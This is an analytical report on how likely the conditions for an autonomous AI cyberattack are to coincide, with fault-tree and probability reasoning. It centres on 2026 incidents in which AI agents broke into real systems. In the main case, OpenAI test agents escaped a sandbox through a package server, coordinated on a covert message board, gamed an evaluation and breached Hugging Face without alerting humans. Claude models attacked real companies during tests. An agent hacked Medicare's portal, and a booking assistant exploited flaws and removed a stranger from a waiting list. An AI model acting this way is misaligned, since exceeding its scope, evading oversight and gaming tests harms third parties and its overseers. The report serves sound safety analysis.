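# How likely are the conditions for an autonomous AI cyberattack to occur together?

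## Which conditions have to hold together?

In an autonomous cyberattack, an AI agent rather than a person chooses the individual steps for gaining unauthorised access to a computer system or interfering with one. Such an attack requires several conditions to hold at once, so its probability depends on how often they coincide.

The attack can begin in two ways. In an unordered attack, the agent goes after a real target that no person asked it to touch, as when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. In a launched attack, a person deliberately starts the attack and leaves the steps to the agent. Both count as autonomous because the agent picks the steps, whether or not a person wanted the result. The definition excludes a criminal who asks a chatbot for advice and then types every command himself. It also excludes a security test that the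 target's owner has agreed to, because the access is authorised.

### Agents, safeguards and sandboxes

An AI agent is a language model (software that generates text, including program code) with tools and permission to use them repeatedly. A surrounding program, often called a harness, gives the model a task. The model writes a command, the harness executes it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write its next command. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or computation. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes a research environment where the tools included a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages. Human programmers and intruders use much the same tools.

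AI agents are now ordinary products, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used ones. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom on adopting AI agents, and warned that organisations increasingly build them into mission-critical environments. Many agents therefore already work close to important systems, for people who have no interest in attacking anything.

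A safeguard is anything that developers or operators put in place to stop or catch harmful behaviour by a model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. They may also add a classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones, and monitoring that alerts a person when an agent does something odd. Developers can also leave safeguards out on purpose. OpenAI runs cyber evaluations without its production classifiers, because their interruptions would make it harder to measure the most that a model can do.

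A sandbox is a computing environment meant to isolate an agent from other systems and the internet. The isolation is often partial because many tasks need something from outside. OpenAI's sandboxes, for instance, fetched software packages through an internal server so that agents would not have to contact public sites directly. This reduced the agents' exposure to the internet, but the server was itself a network path out of the sandbox.

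### Ways into a target

An opening is any way into a target. The simplest is an exposed credential. A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, an access token or a cryptographic key, and it is exposed when its owner leaves it where strangers can read it, for example in a public dataset. Another common opening is an unpatched flaw, which is a publicly known software mistake on a machine that hasn't yet received the correction (the patch). Many such flaws have a catalogue number beginning with CVE, for "common vulnerabilities and exposures".

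A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no patch exists. *Zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines such an attack as one on "a previously unknown hardware, firmware, or software vulnerability". Once the flaw is public, it is called an n-day or one-day vulnerability, according to *zero-day vulnerability*, a dictionary entry from the technology publisher TechTarget. From then on, the danger depends largely on how quickly owners of affected machines install the patch.

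The last kind of opening is an unprotected service, a program that anyone can reach over a network without logging in. OpenAI's agents used all four kinds in July 2026, some of them against OpenAI's own machines.

### Six preconditions

A precondition is something that a given route to an attack requires. Engineers who study accidents have a standard method for finding preconditions, called fault tree analysis. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes how the analyst assumes that a system has failed in a particular way and works backwards to the necessary and sufficient causes. Working backwards from an autonomous cyberattack gives six preconditions.

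| Precondition | What has to be true | What can satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The agent can carry out the steps that the route demands | Skill in the model, or tools and findings from elsewhere |
| Aim | The agent pursues a goal that an attack serves | A person's order, or a task that an attack would help to complete |
| Missing or ineffective safeguards | Nothing in or around the model prevents the action | Safeguards absent, or present but failing |
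| Reach | A network route leads from the agent to the target | Permitted access, or an unintended path out of a sandbox |
| Opening | The target has a way in | An exposed credential, an unpatched flaw, a zero-day or an unprotected service |
| Time | The attack runs long enough before someone stops it | Late detection, a slow response, or a very fast attack |

The agent's aim need not be hostile. If its task is to answer a question and the answer is on somebody else's server, breaking into that server serves the aim, whatever the person who set the task intended. When a person launches an attack, they supply the aim, so that precondition holds from the start and only the other five are uncertain.

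Safeguards and time overlap because monitoring is a safeguard and also alerts people that they should intervene. One way to separate them is to count a monitor as a successful safeguard only if it blocks the harmful action. If it raises an alarm an hour later, it has failed to prevent the action but may still cut the attack short, as may the target's own defenders.

Splitting the attack into six conditions is a compromise. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) faced the same choice in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* when they broke AI-assisted cybercrime into steps for estimation. Small steps are easier for an expert to judge, but they commit the modeller to particular paths, and real attackers may take others. The paper's rules were to leave out steps that an attack could succeed without, and to avoid steps that repeat an earlier reason for failure. Murray and colleagues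 also tried to avoid steps where different outcomes lead to different attack paths. The list of six breaks that last rule, because the path an attack takes depends on which opening the agent finds. Logging in with a leaked password takes less skill and time than discovering a new flaw, so the capability and time an agent needs depend on the opening, and no single threshold makes an agent capable enough.

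### Why the list is not a plain AND

All six preconditions must hold, but several of them can hold in more than one way. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) provides a notation for this, a tree with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of achieving it branching off below. In its example, a burglar can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open or arranging for a faulty installation. These four branches meet at an OR node, which is possible if any branch below it is possible. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the burglar has to listen to a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination aloud. Those two steps meet at an AND node, which is possible only if every branch below it is possible.

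The same logic applies to costs. In Schneier's trees, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. An intruder who can choose freely among openings therefore only has to pay for the cheapest one.

Written out in this way, with the alternatives for safeguards, reach and openings made explicit, an autonomous cyberattack needs:

capability AND aim AND (safeguards absent OR safeguards failing) AND (permitted route OR unintended route) AND (exposed credential OR unpatched flaw OR zero-day OR unprotected service) AND time

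Choosing one item from each bracket gives 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 complete combinations. Four of them include exposed credentials, so 12 would remain if there were no exposed credentials anywhere. The count does not measure how likely each of those 12 is.

A credential in such a structure is what Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, calls an inus condition, "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". The name comes from the initials of that definition. Mackie's example is a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. Nor was it sufficient, since the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. Mackie argues that the experts mean the short circuit belonged to a set of conditions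 that together were enough to cause the fire, and that the rest of the set would not have been enough without it.

Suppose a fire breaks out if and only if (A and B and C) or (D and E and F) or (G and H and I). Each bracket is sufficient and contains nothing superfluous. A is an inus condition because it is a necessary part of its bracket, but it is not enough alone and a fire can start without it. An exposed credential is like A. Capability is different because it occurs in all 16 combinations, and Mackie treats a factor that belongs to every sufficient set as necessary. The six preconditions are necessary in that sense, but no individual opening is, and neither is any particular way that safeguards or isolation fail.

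Mackie's analysis also applies to explaining an incident afterwards. On his account, saying that A caused the fire usually means that A was present, that the other conditions in its set were present, and that no set without A was complete. Suppose an agent enters a company's network with a leaked password, and the network also has an unpatched flaw that the agent could have used just as well. It is then doubtful that the password caused the break-in, because the set containing the flaw was also complete, and without the password the agent might have got in through the flaw.

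Mackie's sets guarantee their result, but the six preconditions can all be met without an attack. The same model will behave differently on the same task from one run to the next, and an agent that could break in, and would gain by it, may still do something else. A model's propensity is how often it takes a given kind of action in a stated setting, which is separate from whether it can take that action. We therefore have to ask how probable an attack is, rather than whether it will happen.

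### From conditions to a probability

The joint probability of several conditions is the probability that all of them hold at once. A conditional probability is the probability of one condition given that others hold, and the choice of what to take as given changes the question. Mackie makes a similar point about influenza. Asking what causes it may mean asking what separates people who fall ill from people in general, or from others in places where the virus is present. Likewise, the probability of an attack among all agents in use is quite different from the probability among agents taking a hacking test with their safeguards off.

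The chain rule connects the two kinds of probability. For three conditions it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This example uses 1,000 imaginary runs and three conditions: safeguards are missing (A), the agent has reach (B), and the target has an opening (C). Safeguards are missing in 200 of the runs, so P(A) is 0.2. The agent has reach in 50 of those 200, so P(B given A) is 0.25. The target has an opening in 20 of those 50, so P(C given A and B) is 0.4. The product, 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4, is 0.02, which matches the 20 runs in 1,000 that meet all three conditions. Each probability after the first is calculated only from the runs that met the earlier conditions.

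The factors can be multiplied in any order. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 runs have reach, including the 50 without safeguards. Starting from reach gives 60/1,000 × 50/60 × 20/50, again 0.02. An estimator can therefore start with whichever condition has the best data, provided each later factor is estimated given the earlier conditions. The full chain has one factor for each of the six preconditions, and a seventh for the chance that an agent meeting all six attacks.

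Published risk models use the same form. Murray and colleagues quote a short version from Wisakanto and colleagues. It multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists by the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and by the probability of harm if it is misused.

When an attack needs only one of two openings, the probability that at least one is present is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both are present. If 10% of targets have an exposed credential, 20% have an unpatched flaw and 5% have both, then 25% have at least one. Adding 10% and 20% would give 30%, which counts the targets with both openings twice.

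Multiplying P(A), P(B) and P(C) as measured across the whole population, without conditional factors, is valid only if the conditions are independent, meaning that knowing some of them hold leaves the probability of the others unchanged. The conditions in the imaginary runs are not independent, because the agent has reach in 25% of the runs without safeguards but in only 6% of all runs. A common cause, which is one fact or decision that makes several conditions more likely together, can produce this pattern. For example, a laboratory testing hacking ability may switch off the classifiers and connect the agents to a shared package server as part of the same plan.

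## What came together in the attack on Hugging Face?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers that run Hugging Face's live service. All six preconditions were present at the same time. Several had already appeared in May and June, and people at OpenAI had noticed some of the signs. OpenAI describes a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

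The evidence comes from OpenAI, independent investigators and Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report covers its own systems and what its agents did outside them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' messages and written reasoning, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Hugging Face, the victim, published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone had identified the attacker, and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline, on 27 July.

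### A hacking test without the usual safeguards

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each task specifies a flaw in a target program, and the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it has broken in. The instructions allowed the agents to exploit only that flaw. The agents went on to attack Hugging Face in order to pass this test.

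Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the attacking agents to an unreleased research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The research model is similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to persist with long tasks and to collaborate with other agents. Only a few staff used it. The agents were clearly capable, since they found previously unknown flaws in software on both companies' systems.

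The production classifiers were off, as they usually are in OpenAI's cyber evaluations. OpenAI reports that they would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would probably also have blocked many of the actions in the attack, although checking this was outside the scope of their work.

Whatever restraint the models had learned in training rarely stopped them. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often wrote that their actions went beyond the task. One agent refused to take part because the activity looked malicious. Another wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." (Many ExploitGym tasks do in fact have no valid solution.) A search of all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

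### Two months of precursors

The agents got out of their sandboxes through the shared package service, a copy of the product Artifactory that OpenAI ran internally. The table lists the main steps as OpenAI reports them.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tried to get online through the package service and failed | No response reported |
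| 12–13 May | Agents left notes for one another on the service, which became a message board | No response reported |
| 26 May | Agents got online through the service | Around this date, a team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator rights over the service | No response reported that day |
| 27 June | Agents swept the research network for services they could contact | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
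| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic knocked the service out | Responders found an administrator-level compromise and took the service offline |
| 6 July | Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed | Staff brought a rebuilt service online and reported the flaw to its developer, JFrog |
| 7 July | New test runs began | OpenAI had allowed cyber evaluations to resume |
| 8 July | An agent reached a public website through the rebuilt service | No alert reported until 19 July |

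The earliest attempts came during training, on tasks unrelated to a hacking test. On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not open some linked files, so it tried to make the package service fetch them. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note on the service asking whether anyone else had the file. Other agents found the note and replied. The successful attempt on 26 May used server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf.

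The research model learned in these surroundings. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates the start of the persistent model's training to 11 June. By then, agents had found a way online, and earlier models' messages were still on the service. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings, and that such probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. The route out of the sandbox and the tendency to look for one therefore developed partly together.

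The 27 June alert was the clearest missed chance. Responders traced the network activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other machines. They had the essential facts two weeks before the break-in. But when other responders dealt with the outage on 5 July, the leaders of detection and response did not know about the agents' messages or understand why communication between agents mattered. A separate team had seen some of the same behaviour in May. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

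The repair on 6 July closed the path that the agents had used to become administrators and removed a credential that many research workloads shared. But any one path was enough to meet the condition of reach, and the agents could still access the package service. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and an agent reached a public website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, just under 47 hours later. OpenAI attributes the escape to a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same product, which the repair had not removed.

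### The way into Hugging Face

Once online, agents in several test runs inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks. On 9 July they also took over a sandbox that a customer rented from the cloud company Modal, where a test application accepted requests without a login. The sandbox gave them freer internet access than the package service did. They did not breach Modal's own platform.

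On the morning of 10 July, an agent found user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face, confirmed that they allowed uploads, and posted them to the message board. OpenAI counted 14 credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. Neither report explains the difference.

These credentials belonged to users of the site, so they did not by themselves give access to its internal systems. About 19 hours after the credentials turned up, the same agent found a flaw in the software that processes uploaded datasets. The flaw exposed files from a production server, including internal credentials. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands through an injection flaw, which made the software treat supplied data as instructions. Hugging Face had independently traced the breach to two weaknesses in this software, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data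 breach by AI agent*. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, described a combination of stolen credentials and zero-days.

An exposed credential and a zero-day are alternatives in the general formula for an attack, but here the agents used both. They needed an account to upload a dataset, and OpenAI told the investigators that it had not seen any agent successfully create an account. The agents instead used credentials that somebody had left in public, and then exploited flaws in the processing software. If either the credentials or the flaws had been missing, the agents would have needed another way in.

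OpenAI reports that in under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker (a unit of the dataset-processing service) to having administrator-level access across several clusters (the groups of machines that run such services). They ran code on 41 workers in total and downloaded four private code repositories. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

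### Detection and delay

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI model that searched its server logs for unusual activity. It then tried to use a commercial model to help reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, but the model's safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), which summarises a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, Hugging Face contained the breach before OpenAI made contact.

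The attack had largely faded by then because a large fraction of the agents on the message board, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed the runs, but they do not know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, but it is unclear how far the attack would have gone against its defences if the other agents had kept running.

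OpenAI took another week to connect the events. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's disclosure, it contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around the package service. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI treats that activity as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach.

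While investigating that alert on 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in, and had found the address of OpenAI's package service during its own investigation. Until the two companies spoke, each had held part of the evidence. By then, seven days had passed since the last attack on Hugging Face and 12 since the agents had got back online. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

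### How many agents joined

The investigators' counts form a chain of conditional frequencies. Each share below depends on the group in which it was measured.

| Group | Number of agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Launched in ExploitGym runs from 7 July | Tens of thousands | |
| Took part in the main message board | About 1,200 | Roughly 1% to 6% of those launched |
| Took part in the attack | About 700 | About 58% of those on the board |
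| On the board for at least four hours before the attack began | 533 | Over 90% of these joined the attack |

OpenAI withheld the exact number of launches, so the first share assumes a figure between 20,000 and 90,000. With 50,000 launches, the chain rule gives:

P(attack) = P(board) × P(attack given board) = 0.024 × 0.58 = 0.014

On that assumption, about one in 70 launched agents joined the attack, compared with more than nine in ten of the 533 already on the board. A forecaster who quotes either figure has to say which group it describes.

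Most of the 1,200 agents came across the board while looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task, so they were not a random sample of the agents launched. The 90% figure describes agents that had already left their assigned task and found other agents. It gives little idea of what an agent with an ordinary, solvable task would do.

At least 480 of the 533 joined, so no more than about 220 of the other 667 or so agents on the board did, or at most a third. Some of those 667 had probably finished before the attack started, and others arrived as it was winding down. The 58% therefore includes agents that had little or no opportunity to join, which helps explain why it is lower than the 90%.

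Wijk and colleagues counted an agent as taking part if it attacked Hugging Face's systems or if its work clearly supported the attack, such as by searching for exposed credentials. Some of the 700 agents may have contributed only briefly, and the figure does not mean there were 700 separate break-ins.

The pattern of participation suggests that the conditions depended strongly on each other. Before any agent had confirmed a working flaw at Hugging Face, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. After one agent showed that it could read files from a production server, the share rose rapidly to over 90%. The flaw cannot be credited with the whole rise, because message traffic also grew and coordinators handed out work during those hours. But the timing is consistent with agents joining because a proven flaw made the attack look worthwhile.

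Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model, seem to have joined the attack too, but at a lower rate than those running on the research model. The investigators' main search matched 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If 95% of the 700 attackers ran on the research model, about 62% of its agents on the board joined, compared with about 29% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages are rough because the inputs are rounded, and the two groups may have been on the board at different times.

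### Why these agents are not independent trials

The 533 agents were not independent trials like coin tosses, where no toss affects another, and treating them that way would be badly misleading. It would give a joining rate of 90% a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 533), or about 1.3 percentage points, and suggest that a forecaster could state the rate with some confidence for the next group of similar agents.

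One reason is that the agents shared what they found. A single agent posted the user credentials and discovered the file-reading flaw. This met the capability and opening preconditions for every agent on the board, so hundreds of others could join without finding an opening themselves or having the skill to find one.

The agents also influenced one another's decisions. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 25 showed signs of acting on an assignment or an agreed division of labour, and 21 showed signs of wanting to help their peers or the group. An agent could appear in both counts. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the others.

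Even without the board, the agents would have resembled one another. Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model with the same training. They worked on tasks from the same test, sometimes the identical task, and many of their runs ended together. They also had the same classifiers turned off and could reach the same package service. Because they had so much in common, a single decision at OpenAI could change the outcome for all of them.

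Survey statisticians adjust for this kind of resemblance with the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of a group and ρ (rho) measures how strongly its members' outcomes are correlated. Dividing n by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would carry the same information. If ρ is only 0.1, the 533 agents carry as much information as about ten independent trials, and if ρ is 0.5, as much as two. Nobody has measured ρ for agents like these, and it can't be estimated from a single incident because that requires comparing several groups. For predicting whether another group of agents would attack, the July 2026 incident is closer to one observation than to 533.

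### The disagreement about motive

OpenAI's statement of 21 July, as quoted by ITPro, described models looking for secret information they could use "to cheat the evaluation". OpenAI's August report also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues, however, conclude that most agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Their evidence comes from the same 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An AI model labelled the reasons each agent had written down, and one agent could have several. It labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Asked for a single main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. They also consider the two motives hard to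 separate, since another agent's transcript might contain a solution or a clue about scoring. The numbers support the claim that the scorer mattered a great deal, but they are weaker evidence about which motive was the main one.

The agents were interested in the scorer because they misunderstood how it worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into their targets, but they held back because they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. The investigators understand that OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they already had. According to Help Net Security, the material they eventually took included three partial sets of solutions to CyberGym, a similar test with many of the same tasks.

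An agent's aim affects which systems are in danger. An agent looking for answers has reason to attack only places that might store them, while one trying to learn how it is being judged has many more possible targets. One coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be connected to the ones running its test and sent others to look for a link, but they never found one. Wijk and colleagues note that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. A vague hope that a target holds something useful can meet the aim precondition.

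### What the investigators could not establish

The transcripts cover most, but not all, of the relevant activity. To test this, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to its author. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. They estimate that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts are missing. Evidence about the precursors is much thinner. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild on 6 July and rely on OpenAI's assurance that they missed no critical step.

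The volume of material also forced them to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They found no case of it lying but could not rule this out. Such errors probably affect the broad counts less than the finer judgements about motive.

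The terms of the inquiry left other gaps. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, though the investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or how it arose in training. They also did not verify OpenAI's own report, which they had not seen before publication. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so the investigators could not repeat the test to see how often the same set-up ends in an attack.

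## Was that combination rare?

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That describes this attack fairly but doesn't explain all attacks that nobody ordered, because other agents broke into real systems in 2026 without messages from peers, and some of them weren't taking a hacking test.

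### OpenAI's evidence

The best evidence concerns the impossible tasks. In OpenAI's evaluations, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, or 22%. Yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. Allowing for the size of each group gives:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as one that some model had solved. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but an agent stuck on a very hard task has the same reason to look for another way.

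Persistence mattered too, since agents were more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason. Some had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products allow. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, with a few helper agents that the model itself has launched. This training doesn't usually cover agents on separate tasks writing to each other through a package server, as these agents did. OpenAI adds that customers' agents work under different conditions. In its preliminary experiments, the harness and standing instructions of its commercial products could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

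The attack needed unusual circumstances, but they were not especially unlikely at OpenAI. The spreadsheet and protein tasks that set off the agents' first attempts in May were impossible by accident. OpenAI concedes that infrastructure faults and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that every task has a legitimate solution. The agents' persistence was deliberate, because OpenAI considers it crucial for complex tasks. Agents also built one message board in May and another in July by a different method. OpenAI's later review found that several of its models had, in rare cases, learned to improvise such channels during training.

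OpenAI's agents also left messages on public websites. Reuters reported that independent researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. According to Fortune (2026), agents used it as a private message board for roughly two months. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes similar activity elsewhere by agents that OpenAI seems to have built. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face. If so, agents improvised message boards in at least two unrelated settings, which makes that part of the combination look less rare. Anyone may edit such a wiki, so the posts were not clearly a break-in.

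### Break-ins by single agents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January 2026. All four happened during hacking tests built by Irregular, an outside testing company.

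The set-up was much the same each time. The prompt gave Claude a fictional target with a hidden flag, stated that there was no internet access, and set no limits on where Claude could look. In fact, a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The usual cyber safeguards were off. In each run, one copy of Claude worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target and found a real company with the same name. It took credentials, got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records. An internal research model, also unable to reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application through basic flaws. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real, but that may have been luck, because it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the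 transcript.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to register an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried and failed to buy a phone number, then found a way around the requirement. Fifteen real systems ran the package during the roughly one hour it was online, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. In the January case, according to Infosecurity Magazine, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a task that had become impossible. It tried to abort but failed, used a password it found in a file, and stopped only when its computing allowance ran out.

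Two parts of OpenAI's combination recur in these attacks. The runs were long, and in at least three of the four cases the model was struggling with a task it could not complete as intended. But none of the attacks involved messages between agents, and Claude did not have to break out of a sandbox or discover a sophisticated flaw.

In July, Anthropic considered these cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, since Claude had apparently believed that everything it encountered was simulated. By September it had changed its view, concluding that Claude had tended to explain away good evidence that some of it was real. This matters for how often such attacks will happen, because a model with that habit will bring it to later tests even if Anthropic closes an accidental internet connection. Anthropic still thinks the behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told Claude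 to conduct a cyberattack.

Similar incidents occurred without an accident in another set of tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, documented 19 actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during its evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* confirms that Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access. OpenAI describes how GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public.

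### Break-ins outside hacking tests

Not every attack that nobody ordered is a case of an agent choosing the wrong target in a hacking test, where it is told to attack something. A break-in at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, is a counterexample.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November, describes an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicine. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to Medicare's statistics portal, where it found a way to run commands on the server without an account. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

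The portal was an old system, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and had repeatedly refused the agent's requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later called the breach "not super-sophisticated".

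Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes the most ordinary case, which happened outside a laboratory. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and reserved places months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it used another flaw to remove a stranger.

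OpenAI's technical report describes one more case, which had no known connection with the July attack. On 26 May, more than six weeks before that attack, agents with web access found six Hugging Face user credentials that their owners had left exposed. The agents used these credentials without authorisation to create a repository on the site and set up a relay for web traffic.

Two other reports give too little detail to compare with these. A Ukrainian news article about the OpenAI agent in Australia mentions that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. The article calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's January incident came earlier. *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans before accessing files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an attack that was still under investigation in mid-September.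 The attack would count as unordered only if the agent's operator had not asked for it.

### The cases against the six preconditions

The table covers the better-documented cases. It omits the UK institute's tests because no single row could describe 19 separate actions.

| Case (2026) | Capability used | Aim | Safeguards | Reach | Opening | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July (OpenAI) | Finding new flaws | Pass a hacking test | Classifiers off | Unintended, through a package service | Exposed credentials and zero-days | 11–13 July |
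| Hugging Face accounts, May (OpenAI) | Using found credentials | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | OpenAI's web access service | Exposed credentials | Not disclosed |
| Medicare portal, June (OpenAI) | Finding a flaw | Research medical spending | Public models' safeguards absent | Permitted web access | Flaw in an old public portal | Owner unaware until September |
| Early Opus 4.6, January (Anthropic) | Using a found password | Pass a hacking test | Cyber safeguards off | Internet left open by mistake | Password in a file | Until its allowance ran out |
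| Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Basic techniques | Pass a hacking test | Cyber safeguards off | Internet left open by mistake | Basic weaknesses | 10–34 hours per run |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Publishing a malicious package | Pass a hacking test | Cyber safeguards off | Internet left open by mistake | Systems that trusted public packages | Package online for about an hour |
| Internal model (Anthropic) | Basic techniques | Pass a hacking test | Cyber safeguards off | Internet left open by mistake | Basic flaws in a web application | Until the model stopped |
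| Gym bookings (a consumer's assistant) | Finding simple flaws | Get a place in a class | Not disclosed | Permitted use of the booking system | Missing checks | Not disclosed |

The aim is the condition that recurs most clearly. In every case where the aim is known, it came from the agent's assigned task. In every laboratory case where the accounts describe safeguards, developers had left out their usual ones. The gym assistant, by contrast, was a consumer's tool, and any safeguards it had did not prevent the action.

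Time was rarely an obstacle either. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact in July had noticed nothing, and Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The Australian investigation will also examine why the government's systems missed that breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). However, Hugging Face detected its intruders, and PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package.

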